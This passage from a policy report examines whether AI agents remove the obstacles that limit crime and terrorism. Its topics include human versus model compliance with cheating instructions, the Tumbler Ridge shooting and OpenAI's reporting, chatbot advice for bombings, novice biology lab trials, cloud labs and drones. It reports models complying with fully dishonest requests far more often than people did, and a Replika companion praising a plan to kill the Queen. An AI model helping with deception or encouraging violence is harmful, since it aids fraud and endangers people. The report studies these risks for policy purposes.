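| Selecting and copying data | Partly automated | An agent helped choose data in the 2025 extortion case, but people had to check results in the espionage campaign |
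| Deceiving a victim over time | Partly automated | AI-written emails deceived some volunteers, but there is less evidence on long conversations |
| Receiving and keeping the money | Still human | An agent helped set ransom demands, but thieves still need accounts or other ways to collect and move the money |

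## What changes when an attacker needs no other people?

Anyone an attacker brings into a plan can refuse to do their part or expose it. Someone who agrees to help may tell a spouse or make a deal with prosecutors, and a friend who only heard about the plan may talk too. Finding helpers also takes time, and the organiser has to reveal something to each candidate before knowing how that person will react. Informants exposed many of the jihadist plots that START studied, so a plotter who looks for help may approach an informant.

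Attackers accept these obstacles because other people supply skill, labour and encouragement. If an AI system supplied the same things, an attacker could get help without the risk that another person would refuse or betray them. How much that matters depends partly on how often people refuse now, and on whether the AI system refuses too.

### Asking people and machines to cheat

The best evidence on refusal comes from experiments with very small sums of money. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues used a game in which participants see ten die rolls and report each result. The game paid one US cent per point reported, so someone who always reported a six made 60 cents.

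To test refusal, the researchers asked 390 people to write instructions, in their own words, for a person and for a machine to do the reporting for them. The machine was GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Another 975 people acted as the human agents, with a financial incentive to follow the instructions.

When instructed to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied 42 per cent of the time and GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. Both followed honest instructions in more than 96 per cent of cases. The wording of the instructions did not explain the gap, because it remained when the researchers gave people the instructions meant for machines and gave machines those meant for people.

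In a second game, closer to ordinary life, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35 per cent of what they declared would go to the Red Cross as a tax. Human agents carried out 26 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions, and GPT-4 carried out 61 per cent.

Three other models behaved much like GPT-4. In the die game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. Köbis and colleagues then tried three warnings: a general reminder about fairness, a statement that misreporting the die is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting it. They placed each warning either in the developer's background instructions or at the end of the user's request.

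The warnings reduced cheating overall, but most of the improvement in the die game came from GPT-4. The other three models still usually complied unless the request ended with the outright ban. The researchers were not encouraged, because a developer would have to foresee every kind of cheating and write a separate ban for each.

The researchers also studied the people giving the orders. When participants reported their own rolls, 95 per cent were honest. About 75 per cent were honest when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each number, and about half were honest when they chose the examples that trained it. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them profit from a lie without asking for one, about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

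But the dial is an unusual way to give instructions. When people wrote in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and in the die game there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people. In the tax game they wanted the machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and the human agent 85.0 per cent, a small difference. The larger difference was in how machine and human agents responded to dishonest requests. Köbis and colleagues add that total cheating could rise even if people's intentions stay the same, because machines make delegation easier and therefore more common.

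Other research suggests that delegation can make people act either more cooperatively or more selfishly. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved more cooperatively when they delegated a decision about a shared danger. It also cites an experiment in which people who could choose human agents to divide money for them tended to pick those who gave the least away. So people were already using others to act unkindly for them before machines were available, and machines mainly make this easier.

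### From dice to serious crime

These compliance rates don't carry over directly to serious crime. The human agents risked no prison sentence, and nobody would get hurt. People asked to help with a killing would presumably refuse far more often than people asked to misreport a die roll. Models would refuse more often too, because developers train them against serious harm much more than against petty lies. When the AI Security Institute asked models about fraud, most answers were refusals or generic information. The models in the Köbis experiments are also several generations old, so their rates are a poor guide to current systems.

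Criminals also tend to ask friends, relatives and people with a record, who are more likely to agree than a random person. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how each agent had reported earlier die rolls, then let them pick one. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. Refusal may therefore be more likely to delay a determined organiser than to stop them.

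Delay still matters, because each person approached learns of the plan and could report it. Suppose an organiser needs four helpers and each candidate agrees 26 per cent of the time, as in the tax game. The organiser would have to approach about 15 people on average. If each of them had a 5 per cent chance of telling the police, the chance that at least one would tell them would be about 54 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and the real figures will differ from crime to crime. But the example shows why refusal and betrayal together are a bigger obstacle than either is alone, and why an attacker who needs no helpers avoids both.

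The reason for the gap between human and model refusals is the finding from the experiments most likely to hold for serious crime. People often refuse because they would feel ashamed, which nobody has to arrange in advance, whereas a model refuses only if someone has trained or instructed it to. Human refusal is therefore natural friction, while a model's refusal is a misuse safeguard that developers have to build and maintain. Other people can remove that safeguard from an open-weight model.

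### Hiring people who don't know the purpose

Most AI agents have no body, so an attacker who relies on them may still need people for physical work. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that agents could hire people for this work through online labour platforms. Each person would do one task that looks lawful without knowing its purpose, so they would have no reason to refuse and little to tell anyone.

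Criminal law has long dealt with human organisers who use others in this way. In the English case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband, not the wife, of murder. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent, and the law holds the person who planned the crime responsible.

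Krook worries that this rule may leave no one to hold responsible if the planner is a machine. The law does not treat an AI agent as a person, and a court cannot find that it had a guilty mind. Its user may have asked for something legal, such as making money, and its developer may not have foreseen what it would do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004.

To measure the gap, Krook assesses the liability of four parties (the user, the agent, the developer and the hired person) in five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. By his count, the party is clearly liable in only one outcome and not liable in nine. The other ten depend on what someone knew, intended or neglected.

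The gap is narrower than that count makes it look, because five of the nine are the AI agent itself, which cannot be liable in any scenario. The one clear case, a user who deliberately tells an agent to commit a crime, matters most for planned attacks. The law can already punish that person. Finding them is harder, especially if they have hidden their identity and the people they hired know nothing useful.

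Krook proposes making users and hired people strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so nobody would have to prove intent in court. This might restore some of the lost obstacles, since people would have a reason to ask what a strange job was for. It could also punish people who had been deceived.

A platform called RentAHuman already lets AI agents advertise paid tasks for people. In February 2026, one agent advertised for someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Krook describes the site as opaque and says some users call it a scam, so it is better evidence that such a service is possible than that many people use it. His examples of agents assembling unwitting teams for a robbery or an attack are hypothetical.

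Criminals already use unwitting helpers, including many money mules who think they have a real job. An agent could make such people easier to recruit and manage, but they would still be witnesses. They might notice something odd, and the messages and payments could leave a trail for investigators. Köbis and colleagues make the similar point that machines in general may leave more evidence than human helpers do.

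Companions also provide approval, and a chatbot has already given that to one attacker. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told an AI companion on the app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen, and it answered with praise and reassurance. Police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason Chail committed the crime. The case doesn't show that he would have given up without it. But Bouhana's argument that lone plots are hard to sustain assumes that a solitary person has nobody to keep agreeing with them, which is less true if they have a chatbot.

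### When a company sees the warning

Someone who confides an attack plan to a chatbot instead of a friend has not necessarily kept it secret. A company that runs the model on its own computers can scan conversations for signs of danger and have its staff read them. The company can then learn of a plan that a schoolmate or sibling might once have heard about. Much depends on what the company does next, as the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shows.

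On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the company's safety system had flagged conversations involving gun violence. OpenAI did not tell the police, and she kept using ChatGPT through a second account.

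Victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 lawsuits. They claim that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account believed its owner was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. They also claim that the company's global affairs team overruled such recommendations (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. It says it decided at the time that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying police. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not done so.

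The two sides first tried mediation. In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the mediation's failure and said the company's withdrawal had led to 30 new lawsuits. OpenAI then asked the American court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was in California.

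In November OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn anyone, and that the US Constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had compared the company to a psychotherapist, saying ChatGPT had played a similar role for some users, including the attacker. A California case requires therapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI's lawyers answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. The comparison is also imperfect because a therapist knows the patient, while a company's reviewer may have only an account and some text.

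A report in June 2025 would have given the police months of warning, but nobody can know what they would have found or been able to do. The case is still important because detection worked. The system found the account, people examined it and the company acted against it. As in many earlier school shootings, somebody knew enough to be worried, but the police did not hear about it.

### What OpenAI now reports

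OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published after the shooting, describes how the company responds to possible violence. When it disables an account, it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. The company says it takes advice from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts on civil liberties and law enforcement.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) quotes further rules that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026. If recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. It will also be able to end a conversation with someone who is fixating on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, OpenAI has also notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates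 their teenager's account over violence.

In the same announcement, OpenAI says it "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026". *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the announcement gives no baseline for judging this number. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI doesn't break the referrals down by place or outcome, so we can't tell how many led the police to a real danger and how many to harmless fiction. The announcement also doesn't define "warning signs". OpenAI plans to publish its first report on the subject in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026.

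In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week, so 200 referrals amount to roughly one for every four or five million users. The company sends far more reports about child exploitation, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 of them in the first half of 2026. One likely reason is that an illegal image is often evidence in itself, whereas a violent message may be fiction, anger or a joke.

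### False alarms, privacy and people who want help

With so many users, even a very accurate system would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose one user in a million, or 900 people, is planning serious violence. A system that catches 90 per cent of them finds 810. If it also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, it flags 90,000 harmless people, or about 111 for every dangerous one it finds. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one user in a million. These rates are invented, but they show why a company needs people to review flagged accounts and why it might set a high threshold for calling the police. A high threshold will also miss some real threats, which is what the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say happened.

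Detection can also fail at the start. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, tested the alerts that OpenAI promises to parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. The tests covered harm to oneself, not to others, so OpenAI's detection of violent plans may work better or worse.

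A mistaken referral to the police could also bring armed officers to the door of someone who has done nothing wrong, and that person may never learn why. OpenAI reports that governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Although the periods compared differ, the company now seems to contact the police about users more often than governments demand to read what users wrote. No judge has to approve a company's referral, so the company's internal threshold for reporting largely determines how much privacy users have.

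Courts can also make conversations public. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chat logs, with narrow redactions that include conversations about weapons. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and an American law protecting electronic communications. The judge found the Canadian privacy argument vague and said OpenAI had not shown that the American law applied to ChatGPT. No one in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest, so the ruling may be of little help in predicting the outcome of a case in which a living user objected.

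Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* warns that people have used child safety before to justify weakening privacy protections. It accepts that safety and privacy sometimes conflict, but questions whether every gain in one has to reduce the other. For example, a company could alert someone the user has chosen before it considers contacting the police. In February, OpenAI announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact, though it presented the feature as part of its mental health work.

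Monitoring may also discourage people from asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may not talk about them if they expect a visit from the police. Ending the conversation automatically could have a similar effect, even though OpenAI says teenagers can still use ChatGPT to seek support and calm a dangerous situation. This effect is hard to measure because people who say nothing leave no record. It is still a good reason to reserve police referrals for signs of a real plan and to offer other help to people who describe only thoughts.

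A company can report only what passes through its own systems. No company sees what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer, so reporting will work worst against careful attackers. But many attackers are not careful, as the talkative lone actors studied by Schuurman and colleagues show. If future attackers talk as freely to chatbots, hosted services will receive some warnings that no friend or relative hears.

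## How far can AI advice, robots and remote laboratories take over physical steps?

Most of the work that AI agents have taken over from attackers so far is done on a computer. A physical attack also requires someone to obtain things, make them work and get them to a particular place. AI could advise that person or control a machine that does the work instead. There is more evidence about advice because chatbots have been widely used for much longer than robots that can handle unfamiliar jobs.

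### The dispute over conventional attacks

Researchers disagree about how much AI advice helps with conventional attacks, such as shootings and bombings. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) are sceptical in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, an article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel. They accept that chatbots make it faster and cheaper to produce propaganda and research targets, but find little evidence that AI has given terrorists abilities they lacked before. Terrorists could already study a target from a laptop with ordinary online tools.

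Glazzard and colleagues base their argument partly on how terrorists choose their tools. In 2007 Ronald Clarke, the criminologist behind situational crime prevention, and Graeme Newman listed nine qualities that make a weapon attractive to terrorists, including reliable, obtainable and uncomplicated. Glazzard and colleagues combine this list with a similar one by Audrey Kurth Cronin, though they note that nobody has tested either against evidence. Chatbots are obtainable and uncomplicated but less reliable, because they sometimes invent answers. Users may also worry that someone is watching.

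The sceptics have some historical support. Terrorists were quick to use newspapers, television and social media, but they have mostly attacked with whatever was cheap and easy. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might attack "from a few key strokes on the computer", but Glazzard and colleagues say that nobody has yet been able to attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation with confidence. This record is a good reason to distrust predictions based only on what is possible, but it is weaker evidence about the future because destructive hacking used to require skills that AI agents now partly supply.

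Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argues the opposite in *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense. He thinks AI companies have concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and neglected guns and explosives, which kill thousands of people every year. He argues that many attacks fail because of technical incompetence and poor logistics, and that better access to information can overcome both. He adds that people are more likely to use even public information when it is easy to get.

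The two sides therefore agree on much of what chatbots do but disagree about whether saving a would-be attacker time and trouble matters much. Research on natural friction suggests that it can, at least for people who are easily discouraged.

Brobst's main evidence is a comparison of two pairs of attacks. The Boston Marathon bombing killed 5 people and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The San Bernardino attack killed 14 and the Paris attacks of 2015 killed 130. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. But he picked these attacks because their death tolls were so different, and they differed in more than information. Brobst says the Oklahoma City bombers had learned partly from military training, while the Boston bombers also had written instructions. This suggests that practical training matters at least as much as written instructions. The Paris attackers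 had an organisation behind them, which a chatbot does not replace.

Attackers have also used AI in some documented cases. According to Brobst, law enforcement described a January 2025 bombing in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from another American think tank, describes a November 2025 bombing in Delhi. Indian investigators reportedly say the main suspect learned about bomb-making from YouTube and ChatGPT. Brobst also reports that Islamic State gives its supporters a guide to AI tools and trains some of them in person. He cites a study that found the Nigerian group Boko Haram using AI to plan attacks.

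These reports appear to conflict with an unpublished 2026 paper by Thomas Hegghammer, which Glazzard and colleagues cite. Hegghammer observed that jihadists did not seem to be using generative AI, and thought they had no operational need for it. Use may have spread since he wrote, or it may be limited to a few groups.

Even well-documented use of a chatbot does not show that it made an attacker more capable. The Delhi suspect might have learned enough from YouTube alone. As more people use chatbots, investigators will find chatbot conversations in more attackers' histories, just as they find web searches, whether or not the advice made any difference.

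CSIS expects AI to make inexperienced attackers modestly more competent, but not to greatly increase the number of sophisticated attacks. Untrained people often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and CSIS argues that AI cannot remove these problems. A chatbot that tells a nervous person what to do next still can't give them practice. CSIS adds that small improvements still matter where lone attackers are already a serious danger. CSIS's view seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far, although CSIS has no measurements of competence either.

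### Evidence that could decide it

Court records could settle part of the dispute, because they sometimes include an attacker's conversations with a chatbot. Researchers would need to find out what the attacker learned, whether they acted on it, and whether an ordinary search would have given them the same answer. They would also need to study failed attempts, since successful attacks alone can't show whether incompetence is becoming less common.

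If Brobst is right, a smaller share of attempts should fail because of technical mistakes, and individuals should begin to carry out kinds of attack that used to require a group. If Glazzard and colleagues are right, the mix of methods should stay much the same even when most attackers have used a chatbot. CSIS says that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks over the past decade, so a large change in methods would be visible.

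A change in attackers' competence would be harder to detect. Few of the American plots that START studied involved a failure by the plotters themselves, so a real improvement could take a long time to stand out from chance. Researchers would also have to account for changes in policing, since a lone attacker may get further simply because nobody was watching.

Governments and companies may not need to wait for the answer, because the two sides are partly advising different people. Glazzard and colleagues warn that spending money and attention on imagined AI attacks takes them away from other counterterrorism work. Brobst mainly wants AI companies to hire experts on conventional weapons and strengthen their safeguards, which would take little from a police budget.

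### Skills that instructions leave out

The value of advice is even more disputed for biological weapons, because making one would require laboratory work. Laboratory skill is partly tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and written instructions do not fully convey. For example, a recipe can tell a new baker to knead the dough until it is ready, but recognising how ready dough feels takes some practice.

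*Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, explains that laboratory workers learn many unwritten details by watching someone else, then teach them to the next person. AI therefore changes the situation a great deal if the main difficulty is finding information, but helps less, at least for now, if it is carrying out procedures that depend on feel and judgement.

A procedure that works in one laboratory may need changes in another because laboratories differ in their water, equipment and local expertise, according to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. The article disputes the claim that AI overcomes this barrier by giving step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting. A chatbot can suggest why something went wrong only if the user notices and describes the relevant details, and a novice may not know which those are.

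The historical record fits this view, though it has other explanations. Al-Qaeda put considerable resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s. Glazzard and colleagues say the group has never shown a serious ability to use them, and they think such attacks are so rare largely because the weapons are hard to make and deploy. But CSIS notes that most terrorist organisations have shown little interest in mass-casualty biological attacks. If few groups have tried, the small number of successes is weaker evidence that the work is hard.

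Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier to attackers. In their view, tacit knowledge can be split into separate abilities, many of which AI models may be able to put into words. Harvard's Belfer Center similarly says that AI can substitute for some knowledge that used to come only with decades of experience.

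Brent and McKelvey support their argument with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical work and built a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire practical skills without a teacher, but not how often this happens, because people who tried and gave up are much less likely to become case studies. Skill with chemicals also may not carry over to living material. Finding out whether an explanation can replace practice will take experiments with people working in laboratories.

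### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

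The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group could use the internet, including videos and textbooks. The other could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen conversations for dangerous biology.

All participants worked on the same five harmless tasks, which the researchers chose to represent skills that someone could also misuse. They received safety training and a description of each task's goal, but no instructions for reaching it. They had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could not ask other people for help. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

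The main measure was whether a participant completed all three of the core tasks.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the one task with the clearest difference | 68.8% | 55.3% |
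| The same task, among people with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did no better on the main measure, and both groups did far worse than anyone had predicted. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a useful benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

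Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. On the task with the clearest difference, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates among all participants just missed statistical significance. It was significant among people with good attendance, but that comparison is less reliable because attendance was not random. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

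After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have had no effect or helped considerably, but the AI models of the time probably did not triple a novice's chances of success.

The results also weaken any confident claim about how much protection tacit knowledge gives, because experts evidently find it difficult to judge which skills a beginner can learn alone. Experts had expected novices to struggle with one task because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of those with only the internet completed it. Some other tasks were much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested.

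Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach physical technique better than text. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavy chatbot users did no better than light users on the one task where the researchers could compare them. Some participants may have lacked the knowledge to ask good questions or spot wrong answers.

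AI made a much larger difference in a study of biology tasks that people can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight sets of tests. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But AI models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. AI can't replace the person as easily in a laboratory, because a person or a machine has to do the physical work.

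Neither study shows what a real attacker could achieve. The Boston researchers provided a working laboratory and supplies, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one complete project. An attacker would face the obstacles that the researchers removed. But the participants could work only during sessions, and they may have been less motivated than someone committed to a cause.

The trial's models are also out of date. They were chatbots of about the same generation as those in RAND's first hacking study, and agents soon surpassed that study's results. Newer models probably give better advice, and people have had more practice using them. But an agent can take over laboratory work only if it has machines to control. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to AI connected to automated equipment.

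### Laboratories that run themselves

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers use remotely. The customer describes an experiment through the laboratory's software and sends in samples or uses the laboratory's own supplies. Robots do most of the work, and the customer receives the data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that trained technicians still work alongside the robots and that these laboratories suit experiments that combine established operations. They could benefit people such as university researchers who lack expensive equipment.

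Few such laboratories exist. A 2025 RAND report identified 15 organisations worldwide that ran them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, argues that most of these are private platforms for internal use and that only a handful sell services to scientists or start-ups. It names Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks as the main ones. Contracts with Emerald reportedly start above $250,000 a year.

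Using one also takes work because, according to the post, each company has its own software for specifying experiments, and customers usually need the staff's help to adapt a procedure to the machines. The effort is worthwhile mainly for people who want to repeat the same procedure many times. When OpenAI and Ginkgo had GPT-5 direct thousands of experiments to lower the cost of making proteins, Ginkgo's engineers still had to make some adjustments by hand.

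Companies are trying to make remote experiments easier to order. Ginkgo Bioworks offers remote access to more than 70 instruments. Customers can describe a procedure in ordinary language, and an AI agent immediately checks whether the machines can do it and gives a price. This removes some of the work of using a specialised system, but the customer still has to know which experiment to request.

The most advanced published example in late 2026 is AutoDNA, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature*. According to the summary in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026), AI agents took requests in ordinary language, planned molecular biology experiments and operated the instruments. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and recovered it.

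AutoDNA still relied on people to build and configure the laboratory, prepare and replenish supplies, deal with some equipment failures and interpret some of the results. The person who requests an experiment may need little expertise, but only because other people have used theirs to set up and maintain the laboratory. The demonstrations did not involve cells or animals. Turner also points out that the study did not test whether novices could use the system for dangerous work, or measure how much it would help them.

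This dependence on staff is common. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock while people deal with faults remotely. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the aim is to hand over the most laborious and time-consuming tasks. Most laboratories have not got that far. In a January 2026 survey of 113 life science professionals, only 5 per cent of laboratories were using AI agents in full production (SelectScience, *Survey highlights growing role of AI in modern life science laboratories*, 2026). The survey was small and came from a company that sells laboratory software, so the figure is only a rough guide.

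### Could a remote laboratory help make a weapon?

Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) examined this risk in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, a paper for a European network of arms control research institutes. They conclude that a cloud laboratory could reduce the need for qualified staff and equipment in the development and testing stages of a chemical or biological weapons programme. Producing a weapon in quantity and making it usable would still be difficult, and large-scale production would very probably attract attention.

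Even for the early stages, Brockmann and colleagues say that customers still need laboratory experience to define an experiment properly and to anticipate where it might fail. Because customers can't watch the work in person, mistakes are harder to catch early. The laboratories also lack robots for some techniques. Brockmann and colleagues think that a government with a small research team might gain more than a terrorist group, partly because it could order experiments through a genuine university or research institute.

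These accounts are analyses of what could happen, and none describes a known case of someone using a cloud laboratory to develop a weapon. The forum post describes the present risk as low compared with other biological dangers, but supports building safeguards before the technology improves.

Customers of a cloud laboratory generally have to give personal information, a commercial or academic affiliation and payment details. Brockmann and colleagues doubt that the current limited checks would deter a motivated customer who could hide their identity and intentions. The account in the forum post is more reassuring. According to the post, staff work closely with new customers and ask about their procedures and aims. It quotes the biosecurity specialist Tessa Alexanian, who says that getting started is more like establishing a client relationship than opening an account.

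That protection may not last. Staff talk to customers at such length largely because the systems are hard to use. If ordering an experiment becomes as simple as typing a request, companies will have less commercial reason to hold these conversations. They would then have to replace an accidental check with a deliberate one, and a company in a hurry to grow might not notice the loss.

Some existing controls are meant to prevent errors and accidents rather than misuse. AutoDNA tests the code for its instruments in a simulation before running it, which can catch a mistake such as taking a measurement before the sample is in place, but a dangerous experiment could still pass this test. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns against presenting controls that stop robots from colliding as a complete policy on biological misuse. In a commentary on AutoDNA, James Zou recommends screening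 proposed experiments before they run. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, agrees that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety plan, with explicit human approval and the ability to pause experiments.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) reports that Emerald Cloud Lab verifies its users' identities, encrypts communications and checks commands against authorised experiments. The command check doesn't stop a harmful experiment that has been authorised, so whoever authorises experiments must know enough to judge their purpose.

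National rules are also hard to apply when a customer in one country orders an experiment in another. Export controls may require a licence to send certain materials or technical data across a border, but Brockmann and colleagues found that many new biotechnology companies know little about their obligations. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) says that current biosecurity policy does not address the combination of capable AI and remote laboratories. It describes a proposal for customer checks and a security consortium of cloud laboratories, modelled on the self-regulation of companies that make DNA to order. Because there are so few providers now, such a group could cover most of the market fairly easily, but it would become harder to organise as the number of companies grew.

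### Drones

Drones are the clearest case of machines already doing some of an offender's physical work. They are sold to the public and let someone observe a place or move an object without going there, which reduces the exposure and travel that would otherwise limit a crime.

According to eucrim's *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*, the Europol Innovation Lab report *The Unmanned Future(s)* identifies 2022 as the year organised crime began using unmanned systems in the air, on the ground and under water. The report calls this "crime-at-a-distance". The Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech* adds that recent wars, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine, have sped up innovation that criminals and terrorists now exploit.

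The report also mentions drone pilots who advertise their services online. A criminal who hires one no longer has to be at the scene, but still depends on another person. More autonomous drones would reduce the need for pilots. Riehle's summary of the report for eucrim lists limited autonomy, short battery life and specialisation in narrow tasks among the current weaknesses of the systems that police use. Criminals who buy similar equipment presumably face the same limits.

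CSIS reports that many terrorist groups have also adopted drones, and that in 2023 the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used one to drop a member into Punjab. In cases like these the drone carries the load, but people still choose the target, prepare the equipment and usually fly the drone.

It is harder to tell how common criminal use has become. Europol notes more reports of drones around airports and other European infrastructure, but these may include careless hobbyists and mistaken sightings, and people may also have become more alert. Europol also says that police still have limited ability to counter large numbers of criminal drones. If so, many offences probably go undetected, and counts of known cases will be too low by an unknown amount.

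### General-purpose robots

A robot that could do many different physical jobs would replace a human helper more completely than a drone can. Much official writing on criminal use of such robots is about the future. The Verge's *Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035* describes a Europol report as more a foresight exercise than a firm prediction. The report explores how criminals might exploit intelligent machines in a society that has them in homes, hospitals, shops and schools. heise online's *Drones and robots in crime fighting* notes that Europol also complains about the technical limits of the robots available to police.

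RAND's working paper *Averting A Robot Catastrophe* (April 2025) considers a future in which millions of AI-controlled robots turn against their original programming, according to The Sociable's *A cyberattack or software update could trigger a robot insurgency* (2025). The paper's scenarios include humanoid robots that harass people and self-driving cars that swerve into traffic. These warnings concern robots that already belong to someone else and stop behaving as intended, so they provide little evidence about whether a criminal could buy a robot and use it as an assistant.

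Laboratory robots give some idea of how far robots are from doing an attacker's physical work. They work in rooms that engineers have arranged for them, with known equipment and supplies in fixed places, and people still have to refill containers and deal with breakdowns. An attacker's surroundings would usually be much less orderly, so a general-purpose robot would have to cope with unfamiliar objects and places without an engineer nearby. The attacker would also need to trust it not to fail in front of witnesses.

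## If one obstacle falls, how much does the harm grow?

AI agents have made some steps of an attack much easier and left others, including most physical work, about as hard as before. How much extra harm follows depends on how often attackers used to fail at the steps that have changed, and on how attackers and defenders respond. A simple model is a good place to start:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of passing every step × harm per success

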